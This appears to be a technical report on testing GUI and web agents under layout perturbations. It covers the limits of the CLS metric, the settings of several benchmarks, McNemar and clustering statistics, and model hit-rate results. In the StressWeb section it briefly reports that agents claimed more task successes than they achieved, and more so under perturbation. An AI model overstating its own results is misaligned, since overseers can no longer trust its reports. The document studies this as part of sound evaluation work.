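Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS) is web developers' standard measure of how much a page moves, and Google points site owners to it to check for movements that could mislead an agent. A tester might therefore want to state the jitter's amplitude in CLS.

According to web.dev's *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)*, the official documentation, the browser compares one drawn frame with the next, finds the visible elements whose starting position has changed, and calculates

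layout shift score = impact fraction × distance fraction.

The impact fraction is the area that the moved elements cover in either frame, divided by the area of the viewport. The distance fraction is the longest horizontal or vertical move, divided by the viewport's width or height, whichever is larger. The browser groups unexpected shifts that come less than a second apart into bursts of at most five seconds, and the page's CLS is the highest total score of any burst. Sites should aim for a CLS of 0.1 or less on at least 75% of page loads, and anything above 0.25 counts as poor.

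If Submit moves down by 60 pixels and everything else stays in place, the old and new boxes don't overlap, so together they cover 2 × 120 × 40 = 9,600 square pixels of a viewport of 1,024,000. The impact fraction is 0.0094, the distance fraction is 60/1280 = 0.047, and the score is about 0.0004. That is less than 1/200 of the 0.1 threshold, yet a click at the button's old position misses. Moving this button alone could never reach the threshold, because the impact fraction can't rise above 0.0094 and the distance fraction can't exceed 1.

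If a banner pushed everything in the viewport down by 60 pixels, a click at the old center of any 40-pixel-high button would miss it. The score would still be at most 0.047, which is in the "good" range.

Large elements produce the opposite error. In one of web.dev's examples, an element that fills half the viewport moves down by a quarter of the viewport's height, for a score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, well above the threshold. But the element's old center is now exactly on its new top edge, so a stale click would still count as a hit, but only barely.

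CLS also ignores movement made with CSS transforms, the cleanest way to move a target. WICG's *Layout Instability API*, the draft specification behind the measure (WICG is a community group that develops proposals for browser features), compares each element's starting point both with and without transforms, so that a change of transform alone doesn't count as a shift. A conformance test in Searchfox's *Layout Instability* files uses a transform to move a box down 100 pixels and requires a score of exactly 0. A companion test on Searchfox moves the same kind of box with the ordinary CSS property `top: 50px` and requires the browser to report a shift. The same visible movement can therefore score zero or more than zero, depending on how the tester coded it.

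The measure also misses several other changes that matter in a perturbation test. An element that changes size without displacing anything scores 0. The browser flags shifts within 500 milliseconds of a click or keystroke so that developers can exclude them, and WICG extends this to events that resize the viewport, which would cover a test that narrows the window. Chrome also ignores moves of less than 3 pixels. The score compares successive frames of one page, so it can't capture a change made before the page first appears, or a difference between matched versions of a page that are loaded separately. In those cases, the tester would have to calculate the score by hand from the two layouts.

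Reading the target's box directly, before and after a late change, is more reliable than taking its positions from the browser's layout shift records. Each record includes before-and-after rectangles for at most five elements, with preference given to those with the largest affected areas. It leaves out an element whose affected area lies inside that of another on the list, so a Submit button that moves along with its form may not appear.

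CLS can still describe how disruptive a late change would be to a person watching the page. It shouldn't be used to set the jitter amplitude, and a good CLS score doesn't guarantee that an agent using coordinates will click in the right place.

### Settings in published tests

Three benchmarks that change layouts have published some of their settings:

| Test | What changes | Size of the change | Randomness | Levels reported |
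|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Perturbed, precision | Scale of the page | 0.7 | None | One |
| GUI-Perturbed, text shrink | Font size f becomes max(0.8f, 11) pixels | Up to 20% smaller, but text below 11 pixels grows | None | One |
| GUI-Perturbed, style | Element order, together with the visual theme | No distance set | Random theme and order | One |
| StressWeb, Chaos | Text size, rotation and position | "Moderate", with no pixels or degrees | Not described | One |
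| SkillShift-Bench, Perceptual Shift | "Small geometric distortions", together with typography, spacing, contrast, button styles and DOM changes | Not given | Fixed seed, reapplied to new elements | One |

They each report only one level, so their results can't show how performance changes with amplitude. No row isolates the effect of moving elements by a known distance.

GUI-Perturbed has the most precise settings. By the calculation above, a scale of 0.7 would make almost every stale click miss if the page simply shrinks. The font rule shrinks text by the full 20% only if the text was originally at least 13.75 pixels. The same step calls a function, RelaxOverflow, presumably to keep containers from clipping text that no longer fits.

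The dataset of Wang and colleagues also stores the target's box for every variant, so one can check how far each target moved. One can also calculate how often a click at the center of the original box would still land inside the target's box in the shuffled or zoomed version. For the style variant, this would measure the amplitude, which is otherwise unknown.

StressWeb's distortions are adjustable in intensity, but Bai and colleagues ran every reported experiment at the moderate level. The paper gives a number for perturbation strength only in a different condition, where clicks and typed text have no effect with a probability of 0.35. Anyone trying to repeat the layout test would have to look for the distances and angles in the project's code. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of the change was movement and how much was rotation, which leaves a button's center in place if the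 button turns around it.

Chen and colleagues give no distances for SkillShift-Bench either. If "small" means less than 20 pixels, a click aimed at an ordinary button's old position would usually still hit it, and any drop in performance would have to come from the other changes. They do give three schedules for a different perturbation, a pop-up that blocks the page, but their main results use only the mildest.

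Their fixed seed is worth copying because it gives each task the same altered page on every run, so two agents face the same test. Their practice of reapplying the changes to elements that appear later is also worth copying, because otherwise only part of the page would be perturbed. A tester who does this has to mark the elements already moved, or a second pass will shift them again. It also helps to base each element's shift on something stable, such as its identifier, because elements may load in a different order on the next run.

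A single draw can be unrepresentative even when the seed is fixed. At a = 80, one draw has a 19% chance of leaving Submit over its old center. The chance that five draws all do so is about 1 in 4,000. GUI-Perturbed's test set has one style version of each page, whereas Wang and colleagues put five style versions per page into their largest training set. More draws per page can't replace more pages, because ten versions of a sign-up form still test an agent on only that form.

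How unrealistic the pages can look depends partly on the test's purpose. Wang and colleagues accept some pages that no real website would produce, arguing that these can still reveal which cue a model relies on. That is reasonable for a diagnostic test. An estimate of how often an agent would fail on real sites should instead use amplitudes based on shifts that users encounter, such as the height of a cookie banner.

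### A worked specification

The following design tests single clicks by moving only the target. Its numbers suit pages like the sign-up form and would need adjusting for pages full of icons or wide fields.

1. **Pages.** Use 200 saved pages in a 1280 × 800 viewport, at 100% zoom and one device pixel per CSS pixel. Each has one instruction that names the target directly, and the target is fully in view.
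2. **Movement.** Shift only the target, using a CSS transform.
3. **Amplitudes.** Use 0, 20, 40, 80 and 120 pixels.
4. **Draws.** For each page, draw five pairs (p, q) uniformly between −1 and 1, and set dx = ap and dy = aq. The target then moves in the same five directions at every amplitude, only farther, so differences between amplitudes don't depend on a lucky draw.
5. **Limits.** Keep a pair only if the target stays inside the viewport and clear of all other text and controls at every amplitude. Otherwise draw again, and log the rejection.
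6. **Seeds.** Derive each seed from the page's name and the number of the draw. Adding a page later then leaves the existing ones unchanged.
7. **Zero-amplitude control.** Run the agent on the original screenshot and again on a version that has passed through the whole pipeline with a = 0. If the two images are identical and some outcomes still differ, the agent's own randomness is the cause.
8. **Records.** Save the old and new boxes, the shift, the seed and the agent's click, and note whether the old center is inside the new box.

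Each page needs 2 runs at zero amplitude and 20 at the others, for a total of 4,400 clicks per agent.

The tester can plot the resulting curve of hit rate against amplitude beside the curve for the old-center baseline. The table shows the expected results if every target were a 120 × 40 button and the tester rejected no draws. Both agents hit 90% of the targets on unchanged pages. The steady agent uses the screenshot to locate every target, while the mixed agent gets 20 of its 90 percentage points by clicking remembered positions.

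| Amplitude | Click at the old center | Steady agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 40 | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 80 | 19% | 90% | 74% |
| 120 | 8% | 90% | 72% |

If the test had stopped at 20 pixels, the two agents would have appeared equal. Testing only at 120 pixels would have revealed the 18-point gap but not the flat stretch at smaller jitters, which distinguishes the mixed agent from one that gets worse as soon as anything on the page looks different.

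In this simple model, plotting the mixed agent's hit rate against the old-center hit rate gives a straight line, and its slope of 0.2 is the share of all clicks that depended on remembered positions. Real agents probably won't produce such a straight line, because they may combine information from the current page with remembered positions, and a button 120 pixels from its usual place may look odd enough to cause errors by itself. If the agent's hit rate keeps falling after the old-center hit rate has nearly reached zero, that would suggest that the distortion itself is adding to the failures.

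## Scoring single clicks on matched pages, and what the scores show

The curves above describe invented agents. The fullest published scores for real models come from GUI-Perturbed, which tests every model on the same pages before and after each change. Wang and colleagues gave a model one screenshot and one instruction, and scored one click. Because the task has no earlier steps, a miss can't come from a bad plan or a mistake on an earlier page.

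### The pages and the models

Each of the 390 steps has four variants: original, style (new theme plus shuffled buttons), precision (70% scale) and text shrink. Each variant has a direct and a relational instruction. Each model ran every instruction twice, once writing out its reasoning before clicking (chain-of-thought) and once giving only the click. That makes 16 settings and 6,240 clicks per model.

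All three models have about seven billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is Alibaba's general vision-language model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B starts from Qwen2.5-VL and adds training on roughly 50 billion tokens of interface data. GTA1-7B starts from UI-TARS-1.5 and adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks inside the target. Because the models have the same architecture, differences between them should come from the later training. Their shared lineage also makes shared weaknesses likely, which matters for the statistics below.

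The comparison of the two modes is less even, because Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 have their own formats for written reasoning and GTA1 has none. Wang and colleagues adapted the UI-TARS-1.5 format for it. GTA1 scored lower with reasoning than without it in every condition. Wang and colleagues suggest that its reinforcement learning or its coordinate-only training format may be responsible, but the adapted format could also have lowered its scores.

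### Counting losses and gains

Three models, two kinds of instruction and two modes give 12 comparisons between the original pages and each altered variant. Each comparison has 390 matched pairs, for a total of 4,680. The table pools the 12 comparisons for pages at 70% scale. The two exact counts are from Wang and colleagues, and the approximate ones are based on the models' average hit rates.

| | Hit at 70% scale | Miss at 70% scale |
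|---|---|---|
| **Hit on the original** | about 2,765 | 485 |
| **Miss on the original** | 241 | about 1,189 |

If b is the number of pairs that got worse, c the number that got better and n the number of pairs, then

flip rate = (b + c) / n = 726 / 4,680 = 15.5%

net drop = (b − c) / n = 244 / 4,680 = 5.2 percentage points.

The hit rate fell from about 69.4% to 64.2%.

McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs that hit twice or missed twice, because they say nothing about the direction of the effect. If the change had no net effect, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin, and 726 flips would split into about 363 each way. The usual statistic, with a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, is

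(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 flips. In the ten-target example from the beginning of this report, two losses and one gain give p = 1, so they are not evidence of a drop.

| Variant | Worse (b) | Better (c) | Flip rate | Net drop (points) | Pooled statistic | Significant separate tests |
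|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (70% scale) | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 81.3 | 9 of 12 |
| Style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 4.65 | 1 of 12 |
| Text shrink | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 2.18 | 0 of 12 |

The style variant changed the outcome of about one click in seven, nearly as many as scaling did. Its losses and gains mostly canceled out, so the net drop alone would make the models look steady under restyling.

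A test on 390 pairs can't detect small effects. At a flip rate of 15%, about 58 pairs change, and the result is significant only if losses outnumber gains by at least 16, a drop of about 4 points. A non-significant result in the last column therefore means "probably not a large drop" rather than "no drop".

### Twelve results from the same page

A pooled McNemar test for style would be significant, with a statistic of 4.65 and a p-value of about 0.03, although only one of the 12 separate tests was. Wang and colleagues pool the counts to describe the direction of the flips and don't run this test, but anyone could easily run it from their table and report a significant effect.

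The calculation would be wrong because McNemar's test treats the 4,680 pairs as independent, but they come from only 390 pages. Suppose a shuffle puts the target next to a misleading advertisement. Three related models may all click the advertisement, with either instruction and in either mode, so one page can produce up to 12 losses. Five such pages could add 60 losses, more than the net effect of style (378 − 320 = 58).

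Statisticians call this clustering. One remedy is to add up the changes on each page before testing. If Dᵢ is the losses minus the gains on page i, the statistic becomes

T = (Σ Dᵢ)² / Σ Dᵢ².

For style, the numerator is 58² = 3,364. If the 12 results on each page were unrelated, the denominator would be about 698 and T about 4.8. T stays above 3.84 only if the denominator is below 876, and an average correlation of 0.02 between results on the same page would raise it above that. Results from sibling models given the same screenshot are very probably more correlated than that. The pooled style effect is therefore significant only if we assume almost no correlation within pages, which is almost certainly false.

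The scaling result also holds under the same check. Even if all 12 results on every page changed together, the denominator would be at most 12 × 726 = 8,712. The numerator is 244² = 59,536, so T would still be at least 6.8.

Grouping results by website is safer than grouping them by page. The 390 steps come from recorded tasks with several steps each, and two steps on the same airline's site can share a header, a color scheme and a confusing menu. A tester can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of websites with replacement, keeps all the results from each drawn site together, and recalculates the net drop. The spread of those drops gives an interval that allows for clustering.

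Running 12 separate tests avoids counting a page more than once in any one test, but makes a false alarm more likely. If style had no effect, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 12 independent tests would produce at least one 46% of the time. One significant result in 12 is therefore unremarkable, but nine would be hard to explain by chance. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), a benchmark of relational instructions, uses Holm's correction, which sets a stricter limit when there are several tests. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to count as significant.

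### Flips that would have happened anyway

Some models give different answers to the same screenshot on different runs, so some or all of a 15.5% flip rate could be due to this variation. If a model hits a particular target nine times out of ten, two runs on the unchanged page will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A repeat run on the original pages is needed to tell how much of a measured flip rate is due to the perturbation.

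If the repeat run flips 6% of outcomes and the perturbed run flips 15.5%, the perturbation plausibly accounts for the extra 9.5 points. If the repeat run also flips 15%, the perturbation has probably added little. Jahin and Parvez reduce this variation by having the model always choose its most probable next token and fixing the random seed. Even then, a repeat run is an easy way to check that the answers are stable.

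Wang and colleagues don't report a repeat run for this purpose, but two of their tables give slightly different results for the same untuned model, UI-TARS-1.5. At 70% scale, the main table lists 169 losses and 79 gains, while a second table, which compares the model with fine-tuned versions, lists 162 and 76. The model's average hit rate on the original pages is 63.0% in the main table and 63.3% in the second. The total number of flips differs by 10 out of 1,560 pairs, but more pairs may have changed because opposite changes cancel. Either a second run or a small change in the software would explain the difference.

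Random variation has less effect on the net drop, because it produces gains as well as losses. But if the tester keeps only the pages that the model got right the first time, random variation can only produce losses. A model that hits each target nine times out of ten would then seem to drop by 10 points on a second run, even with nothing on the page changed. The test therefore has to include the pages that the model originally missed.

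Whole tasks have more steps at which chance can affect the result. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of interface disturbances, therefore runs every task three times with the disturbance and three times without it.

### Scores for each model

The table gives hit rates in percent, averaged over the two reasoning modes, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. Drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

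| Model and instruction | Original | At 70% scale | Drop at 70% scale | Drop, style | Drop, text shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, direct | 92.8 (90.3–95.3) | 89.2 (86.0–92.2) | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8 (61.0–70.4) | 57.8 (52.9–62.7) | 7.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9 (83.6–90.0) | 83.6 (79.9–87.2) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0 (40.1–49.9) | 40.1 (35.3–45.0) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
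| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0 (88.1–93.8) | 84.9 (81.3–88.3) | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0 (30.4–39.7) | 29.6 (25.0–34.2) | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Scaling lowered all of these averages by 3 to 8 points. The drop was significant in all four tests of UI-TARS-1.5, three of the four for GTA1 and two for Qwen2.5-VL.

Some of the hit-rate intervals before and after scaling overlap, but the interval for the paired difference can still exclude zero. Each hit-rate interval reflects how much the rate would vary with a different sample of pages, and much of that variation comes from some pages being harder than others. Comparing each page with its own scaled version cancels out most of this variation in difficulty. For UI-TARS-1.5 with relational instructions, treating the averages as one run over 390 pages gives a paired interval of about 5.4 ± 4.3 points. If the two hit rates had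 come from different pages, the interval would be about 5.4 ± 6.5, which includes zero.

Wang and colleagues say that scaling affected relational instructions most. This is true of all three models if the drop is measured as a share of the original hits. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, lost about 15% of its relational hits and 7% of its direct ones. In percentage points, however, its hit rate fell more on direct instructions (6.2) than on relational ones (5.4). Someone deploying the model might care more about its misses on direct instructions, which rose from 9% of clicks to about 15%.

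Shrinking the text had almost no net effect on scores for direct instructions. Scores for relational instructions changed by 0 to 2.8 points, differences too small to distinguish from chance with 390 pages.

Relational instructions also have higher flip rates, between 14% and 22% compared with 4% to 13% for direct ones. Part of the difference arises because a model that hits 93% of its targets has few misses that could turn into hits, while a model near 50% has many hits and many misses that could flip. Changes in the wording of the relational instructions between variants may add more flips.

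Wang and colleagues also measured how far each click landed from the target's center, and found no trend that the hit rate had missed.

### The relational gap is about wording

The largest differences in the study came from replacing direct instructions with relational ones on the original pages, which lowered the hit rate by 27.1 points for GTA1, 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.0 for UI-TARS-1.5. The screenshots were identical, so these drops don't measure the effect of a changed layout, and they are several times larger than the scaling effect.

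Wang and colleagues test these gaps as if the two sets of results came from different pages. McNemar's test would suit matched pages better, but gaps this large would be significant under either test.

Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the gap between direct and relational instructions. On ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding benchmark, the three models score between 88.8% and 92.4%, close to their scores on GUI-Perturbed's direct instructions. Specialized training doesn't reliably close the gap. UI-TARS-1.5 is better than Qwen2.5-VL at direct instructions but 10 points worse at relational ones. Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap from 63.3 points to 48.7.

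A relational instruction requires an extra search. To click "the button above 'Email'", the model has to find Email and then the unnamed button above it. If both searches succeeded independently and as often as a direct one, GTA1 would hit about 86% of its targets (0.928²) and UI-TARS-1.5 about 83%. They actually hit 65.8% and 35.0%, so an extra search of the usual difficulty explains only part of the gap between direct and relational scores.

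Jahin and Parvez looked more closely at where such attempts fail. Their 994 items come in pairs that share a screenshot and a reference element but differ in the relation, for example "left of" versus "right of", so the right answer moves from one candidate element to another. Of the 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 31%, and GPT-5 reached 27%. On 60% to 92% of the items, depending on the model, the click landed on neither candidate. When it did land on one, models chose the right one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. For "inside" versus "outside" and "visible" versus "hidden", they did no better than chance.

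Most of the failures on simple directions were therefore clicks that reached neither candidate. Drawing numbered marks on the two candidates raised GPT-5's score from 30% to 87%, although the marks also remove the search that makes the task hard. Near misses explain part of the low scores. On the computer-generated screenshots, 60% to 76% of clicks landed within two target diagonals of the correct target's center, even where few landed inside the box. The real screenshots, which come from desktop software and have small targets, were much harder, and hardly any clicks on them were strict hits. The benchmark's absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary web pages.

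The two studies had different results for direction. Wang and colleagues found higher hit rates for "right" than for "left" or "above", while Jahin and Parvez found that clicks landed on a candidate 2.7 times as often when the target was the left one. Any directional bias seems to depend on the models or the pages, so a tester who uses relational instructions should balance the directions.

### Stored positions or smaller targets

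Wang and colleagues report that some models clicked whatever was where the target had been on the full-size page, and they use this to support their conclusion that models store absolute positions. They don't say how often this happened.

The style results seem to be evidence against reliance on remembered positions. A model that clicks remembered positions should do worse when buttons are shuffled, but the net drop was 1.2 points, less than a quarter of the drop from scaling.

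The shuffle is weaker evidence against stored positions than it seems, though. Scaling a whole page moves nearly every target, but reordering buttons may leave a link or a search field where it was. If relying on stored positions lowers the score by 5.2 points when every target moves, it would lower it by about 1.3 points when only a quarter of them do, which is close to the observed figure. The actual share of targets that moved could be much higher or lower, and the restyling may also have offset part of the harm.

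About 51 of the 58 net losses under style came from direct instructions, where the drop averaged 2.2 points and appeared in all three models. These comparisons are cleaner because the wording stays the same on both pages. Their pooled effect remains significant unless results on the same page have a correlation of about 0.4 or more. Splitting the data after seeing it makes a chance finding more likely, so this result is only a reason to run another test. Still, the data don't establish that "shuffling did no harm".

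A rough calculation suggests that smaller targets alone could explain the drop in hit rate under scaling, without any memory of positions. UI-TARS-1.5 hits 91% of direct targets on the original pages. If its clicks scatter vertically around the target's center in a bell curve, and every miss is slightly too high or too low, the distance from the center to the edge is about 1.7 standard deviations. If the target shrinks to 0.7 of its height and the scatter stays the same, that distance falls to about 1.2 standard deviations and the hit rate to about 77%. The actual hit rate fell only to 84.9%, so this simple model predicts more than twice the observed drop.

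The model predicts too many misses, because some misses are clicks on the wrong element and the scatter may shrink along with the page. It still shows that a drop at 70% scale can't establish that agents store positions. Harder-to-read labels are a less likely cause of the drop, because shrinking the text had little effect. That comparison is imperfect, since the text-shrink variant shrinks text by at most 20% and scaling shrinks it by 30%.

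### Clutter and covered targets

A page at 70% scale may also show more content, so clutter could have contributed. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) measured clutter separately from other difficulties, but on desktops instead of web pages. They pasted real window screenshots onto a 2560 × 1440 background and varied one factor at a time. They tested five models, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

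The number of windows made little difference. UI-TARS-1.5 and two other grounding models, UGround and InfiGUI, stayed between 70% and 80% accuracy with as many as 12 windows on the screen. Covering part of the target lowered accuracy much more. The three models scored above 75% when the target was fully visible and below 20% when only 30% to 50% of it was visible.

If web pages behave similarly, extra content probably explains little of the scaling drop. If a jitter lets a neighboring element cover half the target, it could produce a drop many times larger than any in GUI-Perturbed, and the tester might attribute that drop to the movement rather than the overlap.

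Zhao and colleagues also combined the factors into five difficulty levels. At the middle level, with six to nine windows and 70% to 80% of the target visible, the three best models scored 40% to 45%. At the hardest level they scored between 7% and 11%. Some of these errors come from the benchmark's labels. The target's box was accurate in 99% of samples at the easiest level but in only 79.6% at the hardest, where 15.4% of samples also had more than one valid target. Bad labels alone can't explain such a large fall in scores, but because labels get less accurate as difficulty rises, a tester has to check them again at every strength of perturbation.

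### Newer and larger models

GUI-Perturbed covers only 7B models descended from Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a pure movement test on newer and larger models. For each of five models, they identified the fifth of the screen where the model had been least accurate at clicking pasted icons. They then moved real targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, by shifting the whole screenshot and wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. This preserves the target's size, appearance and usually its surroundings, but leaves a visible seam in the image.

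Moving targets into a model's weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and by 30.2 for GTA1. Moving them out raised it by 8.1 points. When targets moved without crossing the region's boundary, accuracy changed by less than 1 point on average. So shifting the image, and the seam this created, did little damage by themselves, and most of the effect depended on where the target ended up.

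This may help explain why losses and gains nearly balance under style changes. A shuffle can move some targets into a weak region and others out of one, which would produce many flips but a small net drop. Nobody has tested this on GUI-Perturbed's pages. Professional software also has fewer strong conventions than a checkout page, so the experiment could miss a habit tied to particular web buttons.

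Larger models weren't consistently steadier across screen positions. Qwen3-VL-32B fell below 80% accuracy on about 46% of the screen, and in those areas it hit the icon only 19.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B fell below 80% on 8% of the screen.

*ScaleDiag* (2026) describes a test that would separate two of the factors that 70% scaling combines. One condition varies the target's scale by cropping the screenshot around it. Another adds unrelated screenshots but keeps the original at full resolution. The instruction is the same in both.

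No one appears to have published a single-click movement test of a flagship commercial model yet. Jahin and Parvez tested several commercial models, but on fixed screenshots. They found that the companies' services shrink large images before the model receives them, which would also affect a movement test. Anthropic's limit was 1,568 pixels on the long side and OpenAI's was about 1,024. Under OpenAI's limit, the sign-up page's Submit button, already down to 84 × 28 pixels at 70% scale, would reach the model at about 67 × 22. Testers can keep this shrinkage separate from their own changes to the page as Jahin and Parvez did, by resizing every screenshot to a known size and converting the model's answers back to the original scale.

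## What happens to whole tasks when the layout changes

A web task usually takes several actions, and the agent sees the page again after each one. It can notice a missed click and try again, so lower click accuracy doesn't always mean fewer completed tasks. But a single uncorrected mistake can make the whole task fail.

### Retries, accumulated errors and page text

Suppose a task needs ten correct clicks, and an agent hits 90% of targets on unchanged pages and 85% on perturbed ones. The table shows its chance of finishing if every attempt is independent and a miss does no harm.

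| Attempts allowed per click | Unchanged pages | Perturbed pages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 11 points |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

The same 5-point drop in the hit rate can therefore cost the agent 15 points of task completion or only 2.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that clicks a remembered position may click it again on the next try, because the page still looks the same. If the extra 5% of misses are on targets that the agent misses every time, its completion rate on the perturbed pages can't exceed 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, no matter how many times it retries.

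A missed click can also set the agent back. A click on empty background wastes one step, but a click on Cancel may clear the form, and a click on a link may load another page. The agent then has to recover before it reaches the step limit.

Many agents also read the page as text, either from the DOM or from the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers provide for screen readers. This text can matter more than the screenshot. In one OpenApps experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, GPT-4o completed all of a set of short tasks in the default apps with the accessibility tree, and 11% of them with screenshots alone. A tester would learn little about the agent with the accessibility tree by moving a button, because that agent can select elements by their handles rather than by position.

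Some layout tests, such as one in WebRRSBench, measure page understanding and involve no actions. A model can fail such a test and still usually click the right place.

### StressWeb's Chaos condition

Bai and colleagues wrote 149 tasks and had a software agent generate ten websites to support them, including a shop, a mail client, a calendar and a file manager. People checked the sites and fixed small faults. Each task runs once on the clean site and once under each of six perturbations. The layout perturbation, Chaos, shifts and rotates elements and resizes their text.

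An agent has up to 100 steps per task. After each action, a script checks the page against the task's checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The score is the percentage of checkpoints passed, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished task. The last column of the table shows a different perturbation, in which clicks and typed text randomly have no effect.

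| Model | Clean | Chaos | Drop under Chaos | Random action failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 54.8 | 6.6 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 53.7 | 5.6 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 11.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 6.4 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 13.4 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 44.9 | 7.8 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 38.3 | 8.4 | 40.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 4.5 | 39.7 |
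| Mean of the models | 53.9 | 45.8 | 8.1 | 46.1 |
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The paper's text puts the clean mean at 54.3%, but the scores in its own table average 53.9%.

All eight models did worse under Chaos, but the differences between their drops are less certain. If a fifth of a model's tasks changed between success and failure from one run to the next, its measured drop would be uncertain by about 7 points either way, given 149 tasks and all-or-nothing scoring. Partial credit should narrow that range somewhat. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be real, but the models whose drops lie between 5.6 and 8.4 points are too close to rank.

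The models scored lower under Chaos, but their runs mostly weren't longer. They averaged 62 steps on clean sites and 64 under Chaos, and three of them took fewer steps under Chaos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main exception, rising from 64 steps to 75. The agents didn't generally get stuck in long loops under Chaos either. The share of runs in which an agent repeated exactly the same action at least twice in a row rose from 58.4% to 72.5%, but the total number of repeats rose only from 1,599 to 1,659, and the longest series got shorter.

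An agent ends a run by declaring the task done, so it can also stop too early. Bai and colleagues found that agents claimed more successes than they achieved, even on clean sites, and that perturbations widened the gap. A tester who relied on the agents' own reports would therefore underestimate how much the perturbations reduced success.

### Whether the drop under Chaos is mild

Chaos, which distorts the page's layout, lowered the mean score by 8.1 points. Noise, which clutters the page's code with fragmented text, altered attributes and hidden or decoy elements, lowered it by 4.0. Bai and colleagues group both as perceptual changes and describe the harm as relatively mild, but this grouping makes layout distortion look milder than it was.

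Chaos also lowered scores about as much as the random action failures, which Bai and colleagues class as moderately harmful. The mean scores were 45.8% under Chaos and 46.1% with random failures, so they don't support treating Chaos as the easier condition. Four models did worse under Chaos and four with random failures. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 reverses the order of the means, to 46.4% under Chaos and 45.9% with failures.

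Both were much less harmful than changing what clicks do, so "mild" is a fair description by that comparison. When some controls needed a double click instead of a single one, the mean fell to 31.3% with a written notice on the page and 26.2% without one. However, the ranking depends on the strength chosen for each perturbation, and the probability of a failed click and the angle of a rotated button have no common scale.

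The human results provide a rough baseline. People needed 7.0 steps on clean sites and 10.3 when 35% of actions failed. Repeating every failed action would have taken them about 7.0 / 0.65 = 10.8 steps. Under Chaos they again needed 7.0 steps. The distortion added no steps for people, but it hurt the models' performance as much as having about a third of their actions fail.

People scored 100% in every condition, which shows that the tasks remained possible. Bai and colleagues also conclude that the perturbations didn't fundamentally make the tasks harder, but this is less certain. The tasks could have become harder without lowering the scores, and a step count doesn't measure how long someone spent looking for a rotated button.

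At each step, the agents received the page's HTML, the current screenshot and two earlier ones, and they used coordinates only when selectors failed. The drop under Chaos therefore doesn't measure only their dependence on coordinates.

Chaos could have lowered the scores in at least three other ways:

- A shifted element may have ended up under another one. Playwright, which StressWeb also uses, normally checks that an element can receive a click, so even a correct selector can fail.
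- The agent may have misread the distorted screenshot and chosen the wrong action, or wrongly concluded that an earlier action had worked.
- After a selector failed, the agent may have fallen back on coordinates and then missed.

Logging how often each model used coordinates, and how often those clicks missed, would help separate these explanations. The StressWeb prompt can also omit the DOM. Repeating Chaos without it would show how much the page's text had helped the agents cope with the changes.

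### Themes, text and screen size in OpenApps

An agent that succeeds every time in one version of an app may fail every time in another. Ullrich and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 10,000 runs with seven agents. The 15 main tasks were short, such as adding an item to a to-do list. The apps came in eight versions: the default, three with a changed appearance and four with changed content.

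The study compared two standard deviations. One measures how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task in the same version, and the other also includes the differences between versions. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half of the versions and always fails in the rest. The first standard deviation is 0 and the second is 0.5. For an agent that succeeds half the time in every version, both are 0.5. Both agents complete 50% of their tasks overall, but only the first agent's success depends on the version.

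For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the second standard deviation was more than twice the first. Testing these agents in only one version would have made them look much more consistent than they were.

The small number of runs per version could explain part of the gap. An agent that succeeds one time in ten in every version has a true standard deviation of 0.30. Estimates from three runs would average 0.16, because most sets of three contain no successes. Pooling the versions gives more runs and a less biased estimate, so the second standard deviation would look larger even if the versions were equally difficult. This matters most for weak agents such as Qwen2.5-VL, which completed 8% of runs in the default version.

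Ullrich and colleagues report that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 63% to 4% across versions, but this excludes tasks it didn't complete in any version. With every task included, the range was 29% to 2%. The agent still did far worse in some versions than in others, but its success rate was low even in the best one.

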